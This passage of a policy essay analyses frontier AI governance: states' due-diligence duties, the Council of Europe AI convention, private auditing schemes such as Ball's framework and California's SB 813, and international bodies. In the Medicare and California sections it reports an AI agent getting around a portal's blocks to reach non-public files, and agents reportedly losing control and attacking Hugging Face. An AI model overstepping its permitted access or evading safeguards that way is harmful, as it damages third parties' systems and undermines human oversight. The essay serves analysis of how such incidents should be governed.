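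Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show how far ahead a state must look. In that case, the UN Human Rights Committee considered the sea-level rise that islanders would face in 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated some of their rights, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. Governments have generally lost right-to-life cases over more concrete dangers, such as a rubbish tip near Istanbul that exploded after experts had warned the authorities about it.

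**Did the state's failure cause the harm?** A state can breach its duty to protect life even if nobody dies, so a claimant who only wants better regulation need not prove that the lack of it caused a death. For compensation, the ICJ's climate opinion requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the state's wrongful act and the damage. After an AI accident, a claimant seeking compensation would have to show that the missing rule would probably have prevented the accident, which is hard when specialists do not agree on which tests detect which dangers.

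People outside the state's territory face a further problem, because courts differ on when a state owes them duties. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state can owe duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, in a climate case that young people from Portugal brought against more than thirty other countries. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, is not a party to the American Convention on Human Rights and does not let individuals take complaints against it to the UN committee.

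### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, the first binding international treaty on the subject. It is relevant to long-term effects because it covers democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights. Under Article 16(4), each party must assess whether it needs "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that was gradually losing control of its own decisions to AI systems would at least have to consider whether such measures were needed.

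But a party only has to assess the need, and it judges for itself which uses are incompatible. It can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to companies or take other measures that serve the same purpose. Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Druzin and colleagues criticize the convention for not specifically addressing extinction. Protecting jobs or the distribution of wealth is not one of its aims either.

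The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. By mid-June the convention had 21 signatories. At the end of that month the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no date for the convention to bind the EU, so the convention was not yet in force. The United States signed in 2024, but signing does not oblige a state to carry out a treaty's terms.

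### A break-in at an Australian health portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) research public spending on medicines. On 18 June the agent tried to get data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks. It reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

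OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August and told Australia on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* points out that the notice came 84 days after the break-in, through a mailbox meant for reports of security flaws.

The test cannot be attributed to the United States, because there is no sign that any US authority ordered or directed it. To hold the United States responsible for a breach of due diligence, Australia would have to show that the break-in violated its rights, that the United States knew or should have known of the danger, and that it failed to take reasonable measures.

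Governments disagree about whether a break-in like this violates a state's rights. France says unauthorised entry into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty, while the United Kingdom denies that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such entry. A claim under the no-harm rule would also be difficult because the harm was small. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister at the time, called the impact "relatively minor".

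The United States has a good defence that it could hardly have known about the June break-in, because OpenAI itself did not notice it until August. But a government cannot rely on its ignorance if a careful one would have made developers report earlier incidents. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Even if the allegations are true, it matters how many of the incidents came before 18 June. The danger was plain once the Hugging Face attack became public.

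From then on, due diligence would plausibly have required the United States to make developers monitor agents that can reach the internet, search their records for other break-ins, and report what they found within days. A US agency would then have had to warn the countries concerned, as Albania should have warned the British ships. These requirements look reasonable because OpenAI now does some of this already. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this let it report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

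California's lawsuit would count in the United States' favour, because it is an act of a US authority. But due diligence also means trying to prevent the next break-in.

So Australia would have a weak claim over the June break-in, and a stronger one if an agent did serious damage later and the United States had still required nothing of developers. Australia would also struggle to find a court to hear either claim, since the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

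### Why lost jobs are a harder case

If a call-centre worker in Manila loses her job to a model built in San Francisco, foreseeability is less of an obstacle to a claim against the United States than it is with extinction, because the heads of AI companies publicly predict such job losses. The claim fails for other reasons.

The Philippines has no legal right to keep its foreign customers. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm through "physical consequences", and the commentary expressly excludes the effects of economic policy. Without a limit like this, a country that raised its interest rates or built a more efficient factory might owe its neighbours compensation.

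Causation is also much harder to prove for the worker's lost job than for the Medicare break-in, which involved one company, one agent and one date. She lost her job because a developer trained a model, her employer's clients preferred it, and her own government allowed its sale. Climate change has many contributors too, but a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, and scientists can add up each country's emissions. Job losses have no comparable unit. Payroll studies like the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues can show that a group has fallen behind, but they cannot identify which workers lost their jobs to AI.

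The precautionary principle does not fill these gaps. Druzin and colleagues answer critics who stress AI's benefits by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the principle. Sunstein still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Losing call-centre work is serious for the people affected, but it is not a catastrophe in his sense.

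International law is firmer about human control of institutions, at least inside government. If a ministry lets an AI system decide who receives a pension, the decisions are still the ministry's acts, and the state is responsible if they violate human rights. This gives the state a reason to keep officials who can check the system. The state is not responsible in the same way when a private bank lets an AI system make its lending decisions, though it may still have to protect the bank's customers from discrimination.

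Human rights law places duties toward workers mainly on their own government. General Comment 36 lists widespread hunger, extreme poverty and homelessness among the conditions that states should address to protect life. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adds rights to work and to social security, which states must realise as far as their resources allow. These rights are a much stronger basis for claiming income support or retraining than for stopping a model's release. The Philippines is a party to that covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so a translator in Chicago who loses her clients to the same model cannot rely on it.

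## The case for developers and private governance

Even a government with a clear legal duty to supervise frontier AI learns about new models mainly from the companies that train them, and those companies can act before the government has decided anything. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model called Mythos generally available because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic said Mythos could disable software that banks, power plants and armed forces rely on. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and others then joined an effort to repair the weaknesses Mythos had found, and that the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank leaders to an urgent meeting.

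Anthropic could do this because nobody else had a copy of the model. A developer in that position can restrict a model overnight in every country at once, while a regulator that first learns of the model from an announcement can respond only afterward.

### Why companies might lead

Jade Leung, a researcher in AI governance, made the general case in a 2018 talk. She granted the usual arguments for states, such as their legitimacy and their power to legislate, but thought the pacing problem, the tendency of law to lag behind technology, weakened these advantages. She also argued that governments lack specialists who can judge where AI is heading, and that they tend either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little too late.

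Developers employ those specialists and see new results as they arrive. They also have customers, staff and suppliers in many countries, so they are used to working at a scale no single government covers.

Leung assumed that companies care about profit and argued that this can lead them to act with restraint. A company that ignores the harm it does may end up with clumsy regulation, as she thought biotechnology firms had with blanket bans on some products. It may also lose customers and employees, and she pointed to the protests that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently faced over their AI work. Companies also need functioning markets and a stable society to sell in.

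Her best example is made-to-order DNA. Most US suppliers voluntarily began to check orders for signs of malicious use, and the government adopted the practice as policy a couple of years later. Similarly, IBM and other firms developed strong encryption products that became the basis of American standards.

Companies restrain themselves for fear of clumsy regulation only while legislators seem likely to act, so this part of Leung's argument depends on a state that might regulate. Public anger can replace that threat only if people can see a harm and know whom to blame, and slow effects on work are hard to see and hard to blame on anyone. The DNA example is also an easier case for self-governance, because a supplier loses little revenue by refusing a few suspicious orders. A developer that refused to let its model do the work of junior staff would turn away some of its best customers.

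A company's interest in a stable society gives it a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy its own market, but little reason to prevent gradual harms. If wages fell as a share of income over twenty years, one developer's restraint would barely change the trend, and that developer would bear the whole cost.

Leung herself said that companies should lead but not govern alone. They cannot pass laws, and she thought outside organisations would often have to check whether companies kept their commitments. She also expected some companies to care about safety and others to ignore it without facing consequences.

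### Ball's objections to public control

Ball wants a middle course between public control of AI and leaving developers alone. He opposes nationalisation partly because as many as half of the researchers at frontier laboratories are foreign nationals, whom a secret government project might be unable to employ. Taxpayers would also have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, and many Americans already dislike even the privately funded ones. He regards the spread of AI through the economy as the main benefit, and a government project would probably slow it.

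He objects to a licensing agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States. He argues that AI carries too many kinds of risk for one body to handle, and that such an agency would concentrate too much power over a technology that everyone uses.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the argument more fully, drawing on public choice economics, which studies the incentives of officials, lobbyists and politicians. Ball worries that regulated companies will capture their regulator, but he worries at least as much about the influence of groups that stand to lose business to AI, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A single regulator would give these groups one place to lobby. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work.

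He adds that legislatures often underfund agencies. The US office that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties, yet it has too little funding and outdated computer systems. Developers may also hesitate to share commercial secrets with an agency that could use them in a lawsuit. Competition law restricts what rivals may discuss, so developers cannot easily share these secrets with each other either, and a neutral private body could be a useful go-between.

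Underfunding is a real problem, but a legislature can fix it more easily than it can design a new regulatory system. Ball concedes that the British and American AI institutes have hired able experts despite limits on government pay, and that lobbying would threaten any form of regulation. His own proposal includes a government commission that interest groups could lobby. His case is most convincing on experimentation, because nobody yet knows how best to test a frontier model, and several bodies trying different methods may learn faster than one agency with a fixed procedure.

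### Frontier safety policies

The simplest private arrangement is a developer's own frontier safety policy. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. In such a policy, a developer typically

1. describes how a model could contribute to a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon;
2. sets a capability threshold for that harm;
3. tests its models against the threshold, usually during training and before and after release;
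4. commits to safeguards once a model reaches the threshold, such as limits on access and better protection against theft of the model;
5. promises to stop releasing or developing the model if the safeguards are not ready.

Policies differ a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify conditions for halting a release, and eight specify conditions for halting development.

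A policy like this is practical because the people who write it know the model and can revise the policy when they discover a new danger. But the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed.

### Private auditors with a public licence

Ball's 2025 framework would put independent organisations between the developer and the government. It works roughly as follows:

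1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have the necessary skills and are independent of industry.
2. Each private body publishes its own standards for safety and security, and developers choose whether to sign up with one.
3. The body audits its developers once a year and certifies those that meet its standards.
4. In return, victims can no longer sue a certified developer in tort (the law of wrongful injury) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. This protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
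5. The private body can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the private body's licence.

Ball defends the legal protection by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone. If a fraudster uses a telephone, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. Nearly every human activity uses intelligence, so a developer liable for all misuse of its models might be liable for almost anything. He also does not want juries without technical knowledge to write the first safety standards. The protection would not cover cases where a model escaped from a developer's own test and harmed outsiders, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

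Whether a developer seeks certification depends on the size of this reward. A hypothetical developer expects to pay $60 million a year in lawsuits over misuse, and certification would cost it $20 million a year in fees and extra safeguards. If the developer looks only at cost, it will seek certification in return for full protection, which saves it $60 million. It will also do so if certification halves its expected payments, saving $30 million, but not if certification reduces them by only a tenth, saving $6 million.

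Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, so they would receive about $30 million of the $60 million. Without lawsuits they lose that sum, so certification leaves them better off only if the extra safeguards prevent more than $30 million of harm a year. Ball mentions the US fund for people injured by vaccines, which delivers a much larger share to victims, but his framework includes no such fund. Adding one would answer much of this objection.

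Another difficulty is that private bodies compete for developers, who may prefer the most lenient one. Ball proposes that if the commission withdraws a lax body's licence, every developer with that body should lose its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a body with a poor reputation. But there are only a few frontier developers, and if most of them used the same body, a commission might hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits over one company's failure.

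Ball took much of his design from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, developers must hire a licensed private regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The government sets the results it wants and leaves the methods to the regulators, which compete to achieve those results at the lowest cost.

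Rare disasters are a poor measure of those results. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have a 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and those of a lax one have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lax one has an 82% chance. The government would have to judge regulators by smaller incidents and hope that these indicate the risk of larger ones.

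Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. Brokers fund FINRA through fees, and it writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. It works because US law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. If membership of a similar body for AI were voluntary, the developer with the most to hide would probably be the first to leave.

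### What California enacted

California came close to trying Ball's bargain. Under an early version of a bill, SB 813, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. In a lawsuit over an injury, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Later versions dropped this presumption, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows.

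On 24 August 2026, legislators also removed a planned state commission on AI and the instruction to develop minimum safety standards. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed both changes but still called the scheme premature.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The auditors may charge companies a market rate, but the fee must not depend on the audit's result. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

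The legal reward is thus much smaller than the one Ball proposed. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the exact meaning of that phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The developer's decision in the example above would depend on how much this reduced its payments, which nobody will know until courts have decided some cases.

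A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check a company's AI systems for compliance with Californian law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, about eight months early. He also asked for advice on placing such organisations inside frontier developers.

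All these designs leave some of the work to public authorities:

| Design | Private part | Public part |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety policy | Developer sets thresholds, tests models and decides on release | None needed, though a 2025 Californian law makes large developers publish and follow one |
| Ball's framework | Licensed bodies set standards and audit volunteers | License the bodies and limit lawsuits |
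| Regulatory markets | Licensed regulators compete to supervise developers | Set the required results and make developers buy regulation |
| Body modelled on FINRA | Industry body writes rules and disciplines members | Make membership compulsory and approve the rules |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors assess companies that hire them | Designate and register auditors |

Only the frontier safety policy can work without any public authority. Without a law behind it, it is also the easiest to abandon.

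### What became of the promises

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as security testing, sharing information and identifying AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight of these commitments by checking their public disclosures against a detailed list of criteria. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

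These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about its security would score zero, even though it may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Still, outsiders cannot rely on a promise if they cannot check whether the company has kept it.

It was also unclear how long the commitments would last. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep them. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not show that they had stopped complying.

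The record on frontier safety policies is similarly mixed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. That is more than many sceptics of voluntary promises would expect, but it leaves eight companies without one.

Anthropic's policy at the time included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed this promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, reasoning that stopping alone would do little good while others continued. Instead, it promised to publish regular risk reports and safety plans.

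Even if this reasoning is sound, it implies that competition can weaken private governance. Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety, yet it gave up the most expensive part of its policy for the reason we would expect from the two-developer example. The Mythos decision shows that a developer may still hold back a particular model when the danger is immediate. Anthropic lost some sales by doing so, but it did not have to stop training new models while its rivals continued.

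### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four commitments. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor should assess the controls, and a board committee should ensure that problems are fixed.

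Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test.

The government might still be able to enforce parts of the accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that break their public promises. Courts might also come to treat the accord as the standard of care in negligence cases. Cato generally likes the arrangement but sees two weaknesses. A new developer that never signed may not be bound by anything, and the text sets no limits on how the government may punish signatories.

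Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a first review by the board committee by then. The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Still, the hiring deadline comes three months after the accord was signed, which is quick compared with AB 1405, whose registration duty begins more than two years after Newsom signed it.

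### Can private oversight be independent?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, investors objected, and Altman returned within days, after which both women left the board. They argued in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Their experience matters because OpenAI had designed its board to withstand that pressure. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to maximise returns for investors. The episode shows that a board may be unable to use its formal powers, but not that profit defeated caution, because people still dispute whether safety was the real issue in the dismissal.

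Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, extends the objection to industry bodies. She thinks Hassabis's proposal would give companies too much influence over how the new body is run and financed, and she rejects "self-interested oversight" in general. She has similar doubts about the independent evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, because it is unclear who would select them. In her view, companies should not be the only ones who decide how much risk a society accepts.

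Ball has a partial answer. The private bodies in his framework are separate from the developers, and he suggests rules to keep them so. Staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, people who recently worked for a developer could not sit on the boards, and a statute could cap the proportion of staff from industry. These rules resemble those for financial auditors and are stricter than anything in the White House accord.

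These proposals do not settle who would pay the auditors. Most existing evaluators are small non-profit organisations. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says they need a viable business model. Ball expects philanthropists to provide ample money. If developers pay instead, an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even when its fee does not depend on the result. A levy on all developers, which a public body then distributes to auditors, would remove most of this incentive, but only a public authority could impose it.

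Auditors also need people inside a company to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is completing contracts with external assessors. Whoever is right, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can lose its best sources even if its formal access stays the same.

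Some auditors want audits to be mandatory. Ball names the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as an early example of the organisations he has in mind, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told the AP that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. Governments can require developers to submit to audits by private experts, and some bills in Congress would do so.

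### Slow effects in private rules

None of the twelve policies METR compared covers effects on employment, the distribution of wealth or political power. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research. Google DeepMind and Nvidia include manipulation, which could affect politics, but METR describes it mainly as a tool for malicious actors, for example in an election. Cohere and Nvidia include unlawful discrimination, which comes closest to a slow societal effect because a biased model could shape hiring at thousands of firms without anyone intending it.

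The accord is no broader, as it names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. California's verification organisations could in principle assess other risks, but the audits that the two laws regulate check compliance with existing Californian law.

Developers do address slow effects outside these rules, for example through Anthropic's economic research and OpenAI's proposals on taxes. But no outside auditor checks that work against a standard. Ball suggests that frontier governance might require developers to give the government and the public information about how people use the models, so that economists can study the labour market. A private body could at least verify that a developer's figures are complete, much as an accountant verifies its revenue.

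The rest of Ball's framework would be harder to extend to jobs or wealth. Developers join it to escape lawsuits, and he writes that a version covering algorithmic bias would have to offer them protection from civil rights claims in return. A translator who loses her clients to a cheaper AI model generally has no claim against its developer, so there is no lawsuit to protect the developer from. A legislature would have to offer another reward or make participation compulsory.

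Ball wants legislatures to settle such conflicts openly, rather than leave them to private bodies or a technical agency. He considers this a political choice between cheaper services for consumers and the livelihoods of those who now provide them.

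## The case for international bodies

A national law on frontier AI restrains only the developers it can reach. Suppose the two developers in the earlier example, A and B, are in different countries, and only A's government fines developers for rushing. A then takes care and earns 1, while B keeps rushing and earns 4. The fine has cut A's profit from 2 to 1, but outsiders suffer the same harm as before.

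A's government may foresee this and drop the fine. Say each government counts its own developer's profit minus the harm to its own people, and this harm is 2 whenever either developer is fast. The governments then face these results, with A's first:

| | B's government fines haste | B's government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A's government fines haste | 3 and 3 | −1 and 2 |
| A's government does nothing | 2 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

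Each government does best by copying the other. If B's government fines haste, A's government gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by doing nothing. If B's government does nothing, A's government gets −1 by fining and 0 by doing nothing. So A's government should impose the fine only if it is more than 50% sure that B's government will too. For a harm of *h*, the required confidence is 1/*h*, so a harm of 4 requires 25%. An international body that inspects both countries could provide that confidence, even without the power to punish.

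If the harm is below 1, reassurance is not enough, because each government would rather do nothing even when it knows the other will act. The states would also have to penalise each other for inaction. The harm from slow effects may often be below 1. For example, a government that faces an election in two years may give little weight to junior jobs that disappear over ten.

### Inspectors and a bargain over chips

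The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. A state signs an agreement with the agency, reports its material and admits inspectors. The agency also helps its members use nuclear energy, which gives them a reason to join. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency with the same two functions. It would develop gradually:

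1. National AI security institutes test the same frontier models and agree on the best way to run each test.
2. Governments adopt these methods at international summits and write them into their own rules.
3. The agency compares what developers publish with what they have promised, and later monitors large data centres remotely.
4. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave the IAEA much of its power. Most members renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The treaty also restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept the IAEA's checks. Similarly, under Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell the most advanced AI chips in large numbers only to countries the AI agency had found compliant. Chips go out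 of date within a few years, so a country that broke the rules could not rely on its stock for long. It could buy chips again once it complied.

Belfield wants to keep any country from becoming a "compute haven", a place with lax rules that attracts developers the way a tax haven attracts profits. Only a few governments would need to agree, because the companies that dominate the supply of advanced chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

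### Certifying governments

An international body could also inspect governments, which would in turn inspect developers. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in 2023. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024), a set of slides by one of those colleagues, gives three reasons for it: the industry spans many countries, harms easily cross borders, and regulation could become a "race to the bottom". The body would certify that a country's own rules and regulators meet a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries.

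In aviation, a UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and other states can keep out planes from countries that do it badly. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat business from those countries with suspicion.

An import ban would give companies that do not train AI models a reason to want regulation. For example, a carmaker that designs its cars with AI would lose foreign customers if its country had no certificate, so it might press its government to get one. But a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car whether AI helped design it, so the ban would depend on companies' own declarations. It would also become harder to apply as AI came to be used in making nearly everything.

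### A joint project

Governments could also train frontier models together. The usual comparison is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which countries founded because none of them wanted to pay for the largest particle accelerators alone. Belfield prefers to compare his version to the F-35 fighter jet, because frontier AI also has military uses. The United States developed the F-35 with its allies and Lockheed Martin, and Belfield admits that it became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

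Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. He considers a national project the most secure, and private projects the most feasible because they already exist. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one on rivalry is doubtful. He expects the allies to have a clear lead over China, but a government that thinks it is falling behind may speed up. A joint project could therefore intensify the race between the allies and China, even if it ended the one between Western companies.

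Belfield proposes the fullest scheme. It combines the agency, the chips agreement and the joint project with stricter national regulation, and links all four through access to chips. A company that refused regulation at home could not buy enough chips to train a frontier model, and a country that refused to regulate could not import them. Developers would have to report and assess large training runs in advance, and regulators might eventually have to approve each run and release.

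The weakness of this scheme is that it depends on national rules that governments can withdraw. When Belfield wrote, a US executive order required developers to report large training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025, so an international agency could no longer harmonise it with other countries' rules.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer. Like the Philippines in the earlier example, they can tax AI services and support people who lose their jobs, but they cannot inspect a model's training or order its developer to slow down.

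A large market gives a government some influence over foreign developers, since few companies would give up all their customers in the EU. Governments with smaller markets have less influence, and even those with fairly large markets are vulnerable to pressure from a developer's home government. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

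Losing access to a model can also be harmful. When US action cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026, other governments had no vote on a decision that affected their companies and public services. A country without a developer therefore has an interest in an international body that gives it a say in what developers release and some assurance that it will not lose models its economy depends on.

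Such a country might gain influence by hosting data centres, which it could inspect or tax. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump said he would not allow US companies to build them abroad, and announced penalties for those that try. The country could also use Chinese models. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A second supplier improves a country's bargaining position but still leaves the country dependent on foreign suppliers.

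Some proposals would share AI's benefits as well as limit its risks. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect international collaboration to help AI contribute to sustainable development. Belfield recounts three French ideas: a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organisation with binding standards. He expects critics of his own chips agreement to complain, as critics of the NPT do, that it divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large buyers of chips, might resent having to qualify for them.

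Whether these countries gain real influence depends on the voting rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from earlier security agreements, lists how to balance global representation with the interests of leading AI nations as an open question. The IAEA strikes a similar balance by giving some board seats to the members most advanced in nuclear technology and having all members elect the rest. A similar board for AI would give the Philippines a chance of winning a seat and, even without one, a vote on who fills the elected seats.

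### What the UN has set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts but do not recommend policies. The dialogue is a yearly meeting where all member states can discuss the panel's findings. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

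The panel is better suited to slow effects than an inspectorate would be, because it can consider employment, inequality and political power as well as dangerous capabilities. But its job is harder than that of the climate panel, which many people want to use as its model. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* notes that AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to rivalry between states. The panel also reviews existing research and cannot order developers to hand over records of how customers use their models, so it still needs states to collect that data.

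### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. In May 2026 they agreed to hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round in September. Later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for their governments to alert each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly the same, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

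The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, as one broke into the Australian health portal, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. But the announcements do not define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The warning would also have to wait for the developer's report. OpenAI told Australia about the break-in a month after discovering it, and no channel between governments could have shortened that delay unless US law had made the company report sooner.

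Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result, which Bessent described on television the next day, was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions this understanding. In a more general account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted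 in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). By late November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

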